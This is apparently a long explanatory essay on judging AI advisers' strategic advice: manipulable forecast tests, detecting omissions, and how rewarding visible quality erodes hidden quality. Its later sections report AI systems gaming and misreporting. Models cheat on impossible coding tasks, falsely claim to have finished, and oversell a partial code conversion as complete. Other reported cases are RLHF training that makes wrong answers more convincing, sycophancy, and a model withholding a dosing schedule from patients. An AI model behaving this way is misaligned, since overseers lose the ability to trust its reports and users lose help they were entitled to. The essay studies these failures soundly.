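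In a simple case with two theories, the shore floods in 10% of years under A and in 30% under B. If a fair coin toss had decided which theory was true, an expert who knew this would honestly report an equal mixture of the two. Alice's test must pass him at least 95% of the time, so his pass rates under A and B must average at least 95%. Since neither rate can exceed 100%, neither can be below 90%. Bob, who has no idea which theory is true, can therefore report the same mixture and pass at least 90% of the time under either theory.

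The general proof treats the test as a game between Bob and Nature. Nature chooses the true process μ, and Bob chooses a method ζ for picking a theory at random. F(ζ, μ) is the probability that Bob passes.

1. If Bob could see Nature's choice first, he would simply report μ. Alice's test passes honest experts, so F would be at least 1 − ε.
2. According to the minimax theorem, Bob can secure the same value, or come as close to it as he likes, even if he has to move first. The theorem applies because F is linear in each player's choice and a finite test makes it continuous in Nature's choice.
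3. Bob therefore has a method that passes with probability as close as he likes to 1 − ε against every process Nature could choose.

A forecaster can also pass a well-known test, calibration, without knowing anything about what she forecasts. She is calibrated if, for example, floods happen in about 30% of the years to which she gives a 30% chance. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, describe a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra that anyone can become calibrated in the long run, whatever happens, by choosing forecasts partly at random.

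The theorems are about probability forecasts and worst cases, not about strategy as such. They show that a method for fooling the test exists but not how to construct it, and using it may take an impractical amount of computing. They also assume that Bob knows the test in advance. A strategist also has to think of options and adapt when circumstances change, and the council can examine that work directly. The theorems therefore don't rule out detecting strategic wisdom, but they give the council a reason to be careful with an AI system whose developer trained it to do well on the same test the council uses.

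### Ways round the theorem

Alice can make the test harder to fool by asking for Bob's whole theory at the start, including what he would forecast after events that never happen. Olszewski and Sandroni construct such a test. Roughly, it uses a fixed list of possible sequences of events and rejects a theory if the actual events stay close to sequences on the list for much longer than is likely under the theory. The true theory almost never fails, but whatever random method Bob uses to pick a theory, he is practically certain to fail on some sequences.

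This would be easier with an AI system than with a person, because a developer could store a fixed copy and ask it for forecasts after any number of invented histories. But nobody can know in advance how long it would take to reject a bad theory, and another of the paper's results implies that a test with a fixed deadline is still manipulable, even if Alice has the whole theory. The paper claims only that an ignorant expert can fail, not that he is likely to.

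Alice could instead limit the theories that Bob may report. If she knows that the flood rate is either 10% or 30% and won't accept a mixture of the two, Bob has to pick one. Once the record is long enough to tell the two rates apart, a guess will fail half the time. But this rule also excludes an honest expert who isn't sure which rate is right.

Milder limits no longer exclude such experts, but Alice then needs more data. Sandroni and Shmaya consider processes for which the order of events doesn't affect the probabilities. For these processes, a test that Bob can't manipulate exists if Alice has infinitely many observations, but not if she has any fixed finite number. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that if Bob may report any opinion, he can manipulate every test that passes honest experts. Alice can discredit him if she allows only opinions of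 a kind where people with compatible starting views would eventually agree as they saw new data. To use either result, the council would have to know a good deal about the town's future before testing anyone's forecast of it.

Comparing two experts can also help screen out uninformed ones, as it did with the advisers who competed on accuracy over the grant bids. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) proposes a contract that pays each expert a small bonus plus his score minus his rival's. Suppose Bob knows only that the chance of a flood could be 20% or 80%. If he says 50% and his rival knows the truth, his expected quadratic loss will be 0.09 higher than hers. With a bonus of 0.05, he expects to lose 0.04, so he will refuse the contract if he judges it by its worst case. An expert who knows the true probability can always expect at least the bonus.

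The contract works only if Bob thinks his rival might be informed. Two ignorant experts who both say 50% will each collect 0.05, and two AI systems with correlated errors could unintentionally do the same. Barreras and Riascos also mention an earlier theorem that two ignorant experts can each pass a comparative test, even with unlimited data.

*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) starts from the established result that if experts differ from charlatans only in what they already know, every charlatan would also accept any contract that every expert would accept. The paper instead assumes that an expert is someone who knows how to find things out. Its contract pays the person being tested a fixed sum for naming the outcome he thinks is least likely, but he owes the other party a penalty if that outcome occurs.

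Suppose two rival models predict whether a new type of sea gate will last. One gives it a 75% chance and the other a 25% chance, and a pilot study would point to the right model 75% of the time. Alice offers a payment of 45 with a penalty of 100. A charlatan who finds the two models equally credible has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, so he expects to lose 5 and refuses. An expert with the same initial belief can run the pilot study, which lowers her chance of paying the penalty to 37.5%. She then expects to gain 7.5 before the cost of the study, so she accepts if the study costs less than that.

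But a charlatan who is convinced that the gate has a 70% chance of lasting would name failure as the less likely outcome, expect to gain 15 and accept. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can make charlatans refuse regardless of their beliefs. Their contract deters people who are aware of their own ignorance, but an overconfident AI system would sign it. The penalty must also matter to whoever decides whether to sign, so for an AI system it might have to fall on the company that sells it.

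The idea behind the contract may be more useful to the council than the contract itself. Whitmeyer and Zhang cite evidence from forecasting tournaments that people who revised their forecasts more often became more accurate over time, even though how often they revised was unrelated to their initial accuracy. Within a few years, long before the thirty-year result is known, the council can see whether its adviser seeks out new information and uses it sensibly. That will help most if the council can still change the plan.

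### Simulated decades

Unlike history, which runs only once, a simulation can run thousands of times. Tetlock and colleagues suggest simulating complex systems, such as battlefields or financial markets, so that researchers can know the true probabilities and give forecasters quick feedback.

Researchers have begun to test AI systems as strategists in this way. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had language models run a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. The models are now old, so we can learn little from their results about what current systems can do. But the runs varied so much that anyone who saw only one could have badly misjudged the model.

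A simulation of this kind is better at exposing poor strategists than at identifying wise ones. If a system loses track of its own orders within a few simulated months, the council shouldn't trust it with a thirty-year plan. A system that does well has shown that it can pursue a goal steadily while the rules stay the same and the results of each decision arrive quickly. Over thirty real years, laws and technologies change, neighbouring towns respond to what the council does, and some important events will be ones nobody thought to simulate.

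Suppose someone simulates thirty years in coastal towns, and an AI system picks the better plan for 90% of the simulated towns. Suppose also that the simulation is right about which plan is better for 70% of real towns, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the system's. The system would then pick the better plan for 66% of real towns (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). Running the simulation a million more times would make the 90% figure more precise, but the system would still pick the better plan for only 66% of real towns.

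To find out whether the simulation is right for 70% of real towns or only 55%, someone has to compare it with towns where the results of the plans are already known. Some past cases exist, although nobody saw how those towns would have done under the other plan. These cases are less useful for testing the AI system, because a language model's training data may include their outcomes. A model trained only on texts written before the decisions would avoid that problem, but it would be a different system from the one advising the council.

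## How would anyone know that nothing important was left out?

One example, such as the salt water seeping into the wells on the new site, proves that the AI system's report on the coastal town left something out. But no number of failed searches proves that nothing important is missing. If ten experts read the report and find no gaps, an omission becomes less likely, but an eleventh expert might still find one.

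Overlooked dangers often become apparent eventually, but overlooked opportunities usually don't. If the wells turn salty after ten years, the residents will taste it and the council will know what the report should have mentioned. But suppose the report also omits the national fund that would have paid for half of the sea wall. The town never applies, so nothing happens that would alert anyone to the lost money.

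### Closed and open lists

How thoroughly anyone can check for omissions depends on whether the list of things that could be missing is finite. The files in the town's archive that mention the low-lying district are a closed list, because a clerk can go through all the boxes. But no archive holds every consideration that bears on relocating the district, such as the wells, the insurers and the school places, so that list is open.

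*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when a failed search justifies the answer "no". In its example, someone asks whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and none of the titles she can see contains it. If those titles are the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If they are the top 20 results of a keyword search, or a complete index of the main track alone, the answer is unknown. In general, absence justifies a "no" only if the evidence completely covers everything the question covers. Someone can collect such evidence for a closed list, but nobody can show that the evidence covers all of an open list.

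Min and colleagues tested whether three small language models could apply the distinction. Without special instructions, the models answered "no" in 37–76% of cases where the right answer was "unknown". They did worst when the text only implied that a list was partial. Larger models may do better, but a council that asks an AI system whether anything is missing shouldn't put much weight on a confident "no".

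What belongs on an open list also depends on what counts as important. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* examined 31 AI summaries of calls about heart attack patients. The doctors who rated the summaries often found that useful details, such as laboratory tests, were missing, but they also praised the summaries for leaving out unimportant parts of the conversation. Every summary omits most of the original, so a complaint about an omission is partly a judgment about importance.

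Judges often disagree about which details are important. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that when two language models graded the importance of details from medical consultations, their agreement was only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set of details. A rubric can make judges more consistent, but whoever writes it has to decide what matters.

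### Sampling the discarded documents

Lawyers have a practical way to check a closed list for omissions. In American lawsuits, one side may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails and hand over the relevant ones. The documents left behind are called the null set, which the law firm Sidley explains includes both those that matched no search term and those that reviewers read and rejected. In an elusion test, someone reads a random sample of the null set and counts the relevant documents in the sample.

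In a patent dispute over a fan worn around the neck, the company Deal Genius had a null set of 590,706 documents. It read a sample of 2,397 of them (0.4%) and found two relevant ones, according to a ruling on FindLaw. At that rate, the whole set would contain about 490 relevant documents, with a 95% interval from about 60 to about 1,800.

Whether 490 missed documents is a lot depends on how many relevant ones the search found. If it found 10,000, it missed about 5%, but if it found 490, it missed half. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can make a search look more complete than it was. It recommends also sampling the documents reviewers have already classified, since some may be classified wrongly.

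According to e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)*, a judge who ordered a similar sample in another case called the number of missed documents "the known unknown". The sample shows roughly how many relevant documents the search missed, but not which ones or how much they matter. If one email in Deal Genius's null set would have decided the case, the sample had only a 0.4% chance of including it. Someone with enough time could still find that email by reading the whole set.

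### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

The council's report has no null set, because nobody has a list of all the considerations that the AI system rejected. The council can still estimate how many problems remain by comparing the problems that two reviewers find. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

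Suppose two people review the report separately. One finds 20 problems, the other finds 15, and 10 problems are on both lists. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, which suggests that she finds about half of all the problems. If her 15 are half of them, the total is about 30:

total ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together they have found 25 different problems, so about 5 remain unseen. This estimate is about a single report, whereas an elusion rate describes a whole set of documents. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) also notes that the method can assess individual items.

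With only two reviewers, chance has a large effect on the estimate. If the same two lists shared 7 problems, the estimated total would be 43, and if they shared 13, it would be 23. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) says that suitable estimates require at least four inspectors.

Adding reviewers will not correct the estimate if they all tend to miss the same problems. Suppose the report has 50 problems, and each of two reviewers finds 80% of the 20 easy ones and 10% of the 30 hard ones, or 19 on average. About 13 of these will be on both lists, because both reviewers find most of the easy problems. If all 50 had been equally hard to find, only about 7 would have been on both lists. The estimated total is 19 × 19 / 13, or about 28. Together the reviewers have found 25 problems, so the council would think that about 3 remain when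 there are really about 25.

Two AI reviewers with correlated errors could mislead the council in this way, because their similar lists would suggest that little had been missed. The opposite error occurs when reviewers look for different things. *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI systems, describes a case where two reviewers found no problems in common. The formula then divides by zero and gives no estimate.

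The method also assumes a fixed number of things to find. That is reasonable for arithmetic mistakes, but less so for missing considerations. One reviewer might count the salty wells as one omission, while another counts their effects on drinking water, farming and house prices as three. The estimate therefore covers only the kinds of omission these reviewers recognise, and it depends on how they count them.

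### What silence can reveal

An adviser may also know about a problem and prefer not to mention it. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that such silence can reveal the problem. Suppose the quality of used boats ranges evenly from 0 to 100, and every seller has a certificate of his boat's quality that he can show or hide but can't forge. If buyers assume that a boat with a hidden certificate is average, at 50, every seller with a better boat will show his certificate. The remaining boats average 25, so sellers with boats above 25 will now show theirs too. This continues until only sellers of the worst boats hide their certificates, and buyers can safely assume that any boat with a hidden certificate is among the worst.

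The argument depends on buyers knowing that every seller has a certificate. Suppose the owner of the town's new site wants to sell it and may have tested the groundwater. The council thinks there is a 30% chance of salt and a 50% chance that he ran the test. He would publish a good result and hide a bad one. There is a 50% chance that he is silent because he ran no test, and a 15% chance that he is silent because the test found salt. Salt is also present in 30% of the cases where he ran no test, which adds another 15%. The chance of silence is therefore 65%, and the chance of silence with salt is 30%, so his silence should raise the council's estimate from 30% to 30/65, or about 46%. If the council knew that he had run the test, his silence would raise the estimate to 100%.

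If the council has never thought about the wells, it won't notice that the owner hasn't mentioned them. A long report leaves out thousands of subjects, and most of those omissions mean nothing. Legal duties to disclose particular facts help partly because people then know which omissions to look for. The 1981 argument also assumes that the speaker is deliberately holding something back. The council can't infer anything about the water from the silence of an AI system that never considered the wells, because the system would have left them out whether the water was salty or fresh.

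### Asking AI systems to find omissions

The council could ask a second AI system to look for omissions, but language models have been much better at spotting additions to a text than deletions from it. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, then asked what was missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code.

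The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71% on a score that penalises both missed omissions and false ones. No model scored above 40% on the code. Fu and colleagues also tested three of the models on poems and code with lines inserted instead of removed. These models scored at least 86% on the insertions and, on average, 56.9% lower on the omissions. The researchers suggest that omissions are harder to detect because a model's attention mechanism links pieces of text to one another, and a gap contains no text to link to. When they marked each gap with a placeholder, scores rose by 35.7% on average.

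These results are for 2025 models working without tools. Current AI systems can write and run a simple program that compares two files and lists every missing line. The council has a harder problem because it has no complete original to compare the report with.

Fox and colleagues studied a more realistic task in 2026. AI tools now draft notes from medical consultations, and a second model often checks the notes against the transcript. The researchers built pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, then tested whether AI judges gave the flawed note a lower score. Eight versions of the judge did so 79–94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50–63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would score 50%. When judging one note at a time, none of them reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than complete ones.

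The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note. One version of this method found 25% of the incomplete notes and raised false alarms on 3% of the complete ones. Another found 37%, with false alarms on 6%, so even the better version missed most of the incomplete notes. The main tests used one family of models, though a second family showed the same gap between detecting additions and detecting omissions. The main tests also didn't let the ordinary judges reason before answering. Fox works for Composo, a company that runs such judges.

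The checklist works because it breaks "is anything missing?" into many questions like "is this fact present?". This is possible with a transcript because it contains everything the speakers said. Fox and colleagues extracted facts from consultations and recovered 646 of the 650 that the consultations' writers had listed in advance. The same can't be done for moving a district, because no record contains everything that bears on it.

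### Omissions in medical advice

Medical advice is closer to the town's problem, because the adviser has to think of what to recommend. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, based a test on 100 real questions from general physicians to specialists. To cover as many of the possible recommendations as they could, they wrote out 4,249 actions, about 42 per case, and had three physicians rate each one. They counted it as an error of omission when an AI system left out an action that the physicians considered appropriate.

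The mid-2026 version of the study covers 20 language models and four AI tools designed for clinical use. Depending on the system, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9–24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system's advice was safer.

The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the system had implied it without stating it. The list of actions may also have gaps. Eight language models drafted it before physicians reviewed it, so an action that none of the models proposed might not be on it. If so, the test would not penalise a system for leaving that action out.

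Records and summaries raise a similar concern, but raters can compare them with the source material. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an audit by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences in AI-written clinical notes, which found a 3.45% omission rate and a 1.47% rate of invented content. Fox and colleagues cite three other audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors.

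People leave things out too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters scored the AI summary above the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it had not omitted important information. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians answered some of the questions with help from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. The physicians often left out appropriate recommendations the assistant had given them, so a plan can be incomplete even when the AI system's answer was complete.

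### What the system knew and what it never considered

An AI system may leave out the salty wells because it knew about them and didn't say so, or because it never thought of them. The report looks the same in both cases, but the council would need a different remedy for each.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tried to distinguish information a model lacks from information it withholds by presenting the same medical problem once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's. In one case, a patient who takes a high dose of the sedative alprazolam has ten days of pills left and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. When the patient asked how to reduce the dose, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026, refused to give a schedule in all five graded answers. When a psychiatrist asked, it gave one in all five, so it was clearly able to suggest a schedule.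 It may still have had good reason to be cautious, since ten days is too short for a safe full reduction according to the study's own reference answer.

Across 22 such pairs of questions, all five models in the main comparison omitted more when the patient asked, by an average of 0.38 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Llama 4, an older model from Meta, omitted a lot in both versions, which suggests that it often lacked the knowledge.

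The size of these differences is uncertain because the paired questions also varied in wording and clinical detail, and because Claude Opus scored the answers, including its own. A different AI judge put the average difference at 0.22 and found almost no difference for Claude Opus. The alprazolam answers are stronger evidence of withholding than the averages, because anyone can see that one set contains a schedule and the other doesn't.

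NOHARM offers another sign that models leave out things they know. General-purpose models did better when the instructions asked for complete recommendations, so they probably already knew some of what they had left out. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that models may also recognise that a question lacks essential information, yet give a definite answer instead of mentioning the gap.

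The council can address omissions of this kind by asking for a fuller answer, phrasing the question as an engineer would, or asking directly about the wells. The developer can change training that penalizes a model for saying too much but rarely for saying too little. Researchers may also be able to look for unstated knowledge in the model's internal activations.

But a correct answer to a direct question doesn't prove that the system had deliberately left the information out. It may know that heavy pumping near the coast draws salt water into wells and never have connected that fact with the new site. Asking about the wells fixes this omission too, but someone on the council has to think of them first.

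Asking the system to be more forthcoming won't help if it doesn't have the information. A resident may know that her well tasted odd last summer, though no document records it. The council therefore needs people and AI systems with different knowledge. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies did better than a model reviewing its own work, probably because the different models' mistakes overlapped less.

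The council can make better use of these reviewers by asking them to list what matters before they read the report, so that the report doesn't narrow their thinking. It can then check the report for each item on their lists, much as the better AI judges checked the clinical notes. This will find a missing item only if at least one reviewer listed it.

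## What happens when AI systems are rewarded for what looks good?

Rewarding measurable qualities can make hidden ones worse. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the tasks. Paying for those tasks draws effort away from the others. For example, teachers paid according to their pupils' test results may spend less time encouraging curiosity, which the tests don't measure.

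The same can happen to an AI system if its developer trains it on scores that reflect only what reviewers can see.

### Ten hours of effort

Suppose the AI system has ten hours of computing time for its report on the coastal town. It can use them to improve visible quality, such as clear prose and a tidy cost table, or hidden quality, by searching for considerations like the salty wells. For illustration, let each quality equal ten times the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hour adds more than the tenth. The council values both qualities equally and would like the system to spend five hours on each.

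| What the score rewards | Hours on visible quality | Hours on hidden quality | Visible quality | Hidden quality | Total value to the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both qualities in full | 5 | 5 | 22 | 22 | 45 |
| Visible quality and half of hidden quality | 8 | 2 | 28 | 14 | 42 |
| Visible quality only | 10 | 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 |

If the score depends only on visible quality, the system scores highest by spending all ten hours on it. The resulting report looks 41% better to reviewers than one with the hours split evenly between visible and hidden quality, but it is worth 29% less to the town.

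The middle row shows that an imperfect check can prevent most of the loss. If the score picks up half of the hidden quality, the system scores highest by spending (1/2)², or a quarter, as many hours on hidden quality as on visible quality. It spends two hours on hidden quality and eight on visible quality, and the report loses only 5% of its value.

Holmström and Milgrom also concluded that an employer who can't measure an important task may do better to pay less for the tasks that can be measured. An employee on a fixed salary gains nothing by neglecting the unmeasured work, so she may divide her time as the employer asks. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is probably to stop training before the score is as high as training could make it.

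In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train a separate reward model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the original model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings, which doesn't require the model to want a reward. Whatever raises the predicted ratings becomes more common, whether or not it makes the answers better.

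### The defects that remain

Training also changes which mistakes are left. Suppose an early version of the system makes 100 mistakes in a batch of reports. Sixty are mistakes such as wrong totals, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and forty are mistakes such as missing considerations, which they catch 10% of the time. The reviewers therefore find 58.

If training removes each kind of mistake in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 6 of the first kind and 36 of the second remain. The reports now contain 42 mistakes instead of 100, but reviewers find only about 9 of them, so the share they catch has dropped from 58% to 21%. The number of mistakes they find has fallen by 84%, while the actual number has fallen by 58%, so a council that relied on their findings would overestimate the improvement.

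This selection doesn't add mistakes, but the reports could get worse if training also rewards whatever makes a mistake harder to notice, such as a confident tone.

### Errors without any intent to deceive

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, applies this reasoning to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The paper examines a plan to have AI systems do a growing share of the research on whether the next generation of systems is safe. That research would end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).

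They assume the systems doing the research are not scheming either, but argue in four steps that the assessment could still look convincing and be badly wrong.

1. Researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to cause serious harm and watch what it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.
2. Deciding what those substitutes show about the real system is a hard-to-supervise task. Experts have often made such judgments badly, as when nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether".
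3. A system trained on flawed human judgments will make mistakes, and they will tend to be mistakes that human reviewers miss.
4. Later experiments corrected the physicists. An overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' research errors to be harder to spot than people's. Some will be unlike human mistakes. For example, an AI system might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. AI systems can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. If AI systems also design the measures of safety, a flaw in one measure will affect every study that uses it. Even if every study is right, the overall safety assessment could be wrong if whoever combines the studies overlooks the assumptions they share.

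The paper cites two results from 2026 as signs that current models already favour apparent success. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The testers knew the tasks had no honest solution, so they could easily recognise these failures. The figures don't measure how many errors go unnoticed in ordinary research.

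The case relies on argument rather than measurement. It gives good reasons to expect that the remaining errors will be hard to find, but it is less clear that there will be more of them than in human research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest this only as a possibility. In the example of the 100 mistakes, training made the reports harder to check but also more accurate.

### Overselling work that is hard to check

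In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research described similar problems in everyday use in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He writes that AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. He saw this mostly on large or difficult tasks that no program could easily check.

In one case Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert some code to a different way of running tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because nothing they tested had changed. The model described the result as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it had not.

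Asking a second AI system to review the work helped, but the first system's write-up sometimes misled the reviewer. This occasionally happened even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Runs in which the first system cheated could also look better to a reviewer than runs in which it achieved more without cheating.

Greenblatt doubts that the models were sabotaging his work on purpose. He suspects that developers did a poor job of grading hard-to-check tasks during training and so rewarded the appearance of success.

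This is largely one practitioner's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, though he drew on what others told him too. He often leaves systems to work alone for long periods on very hard problems, and he expects fewer such failures in ordinary programming under close supervision. He also couldn't always tell whether a model was misrepresenting its work or just couldn't do it.

Several of the failures stayed hidden only until he asked a direct question. The council could also ask its system whether it had really searched for omissions. But the system can't determine whether a thirty-year plan is wise by reviewing its own actions.

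### A disputed experiment

An early experiment seemed to show that ordinary training makes wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small language model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

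After the training, people's approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points for the programs and by 6.0 or 9.4 points for the answers, depending on the reward model. Correctness hardly improved. With one of the reward models, people accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%. Some answers attributed invented evidence to the story, and the programs became harder to read.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later reported serious problems in the earlier paper's code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the language model received fewer than 500 tokens of each story during training. In 86–88% of cases, the shortened story didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could score an argument only on how plausible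 it sounded.

When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human judges. When they kept the newer model and shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team, Wen and colleagues, who stand by their claim. They point out that popular training software often shortens texts and that real reviewers don't have time to check a long document for every answer.

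The original figures are therefore weak evidence about normal training, but the dispute helps show when the problem arises. Correctness was hidden from the reward model unless it had the full story, in which case training could reward correct answers. In the faulty set-up, correctness mostly failed to improve, a milder result than in the ten-hour example, where the hidden quality fell to zero.

Fluri and his co-authors accept that training on feedback can produce misleading models, and say it has already done so in products trained on users' reactions. In one well-known case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports another experiment, in which RLHF raised satisfaction ratings, with more than 80% of answers getting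 the top one. On one of the tests, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

### How much AI use has hidden qualities?

The latest usage studies show only roughly how often people rely on AI systems for advice, value judgments, risk assessments, strategies or complete accounts of a problem.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorts conversations with its Claude models by their main output. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth.

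OpenAI uses different categories. Its *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the leading uses of ChatGPT are practical guidance, writing and seeking information. People are more than twice as likely at work as outside work to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, also sorts messages by topic and by whether the user is asking for information, requesting a piece of work or expressing a feeling.

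Personal advice is closest to one of the five classes. Anthropic sampled roughly 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 (6%) in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these advice conversations, according to a passage from the study quoted in Willison (2026). The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. These figures cover only the sycophancy that the classifier could recognise.

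None of these studies sorts AI use into the five classes. The category "Documents and reports" could include both a routine letter and a plan to relocate a district. The studies also count conversations or messages without weighing their consequences, so a request for a recipe counts as much as the council's request for a flood plan. The claim that hidden qualities will dominate consequential use is therefore a forecast.

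The main economic argument comes from *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), which compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. AI systems take over measurable work first, and the cost of doing it falls towards the price of computing. The time people have for checking grows much more slowly than the amount of work. If AI systems produced eight times as much work next year and reviewers had the same hours, the reviewers could check only an eighth of it as thoroughly as before.

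Catalini and colleagues note that the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people could check in seconds. Longer tasks are harder to check, but competition still gives firms a reason to use the results. The firm gets the savings, while other people may bear some of the harm from the mistakes.

Anthropic is an early example of the shortage of people to check AI work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The company has also been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions. Catalini and colleagues warn that this kind of change could leave fewer experienced people to check AI work later. But a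 company that builds AI systems is hardly typical, and output that nobody has time to read now could still be read later.

The theory also allows for a future in which AI systems take over measurable work first, people keep the unmeasured work, and AI output remains mostly checkable. Scientific research is a possible example. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions in a study of research use. Scientists rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to results. This fits the theory only loosely, since gathering data may be hard to automate simply because it requires a laboratory.

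For the forecast to come true, people must also give AI work that they can't check. Some public services are already considering this. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) describes efforts to promote general-purpose AI in policing for summarising intelligence and prioritising cases. Such summaries can omit relevant evidence without the reader noticing.

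### Whether better models improve what nobody measures

Better models may improve on unmeasured qualities too, because visible and hidden qualities often have the same causes. A system with more knowledge of coastal geology will probably write a more convincing report and be more likely to account for the wells.

The ten-hour example can also support this view. If the score reflects half of the hidden quality, a system with 25 hours would spend five of them looking for omissions, as many as the council originally wanted. But if the score reflects none of it, the system would spend no time on omissions, even with a thousand hours. The time spent on omissions therefore depends heavily on whether the hidden quality affects the score at all.

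Training can sometimes help a lot, as the rise in accuracy from 49% to 72% shows. Greenblatt also expects progress, partly because overselling makes AI systems less useful to paying customers. He gives a 70% chance that the behaviour he described will be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be a main obstacle to using the systems, and a 45% chance that it will be almost completely gone. But he thinks similar problems will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it.

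Greenblatt is also sceptical of developers' own reports of progress. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, as its best-aligned release "on essentially every dimension we can measure". Greenblatt notes that it cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks even when clearly told not to. He also suspects that companies make more progress on the qualities they measure than on others.

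A 2025 study by Rein, cited by Relins and Birks, supports that suspicion. In it, AI-written code passed its automatic tests but was often still unfit for use. Programming is one of the easiest areas in which to check AI work, yet even there, passing the tests didn't guarantee the qualities they left out.

To find out whether hidden qualities improve, researchers need tasks on which someone knows the right answer but the people rating the system don't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge and other people can't. A developer could train a system on non-experts' ratings, then ask the experts whether its work had got better or worse. Hydrologists could judge the system's work on the salt water under the town's new site, but no expert could provide the right answer on whether relocation was fair to the families.

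## Can comparing answers reveal what no judge can check?

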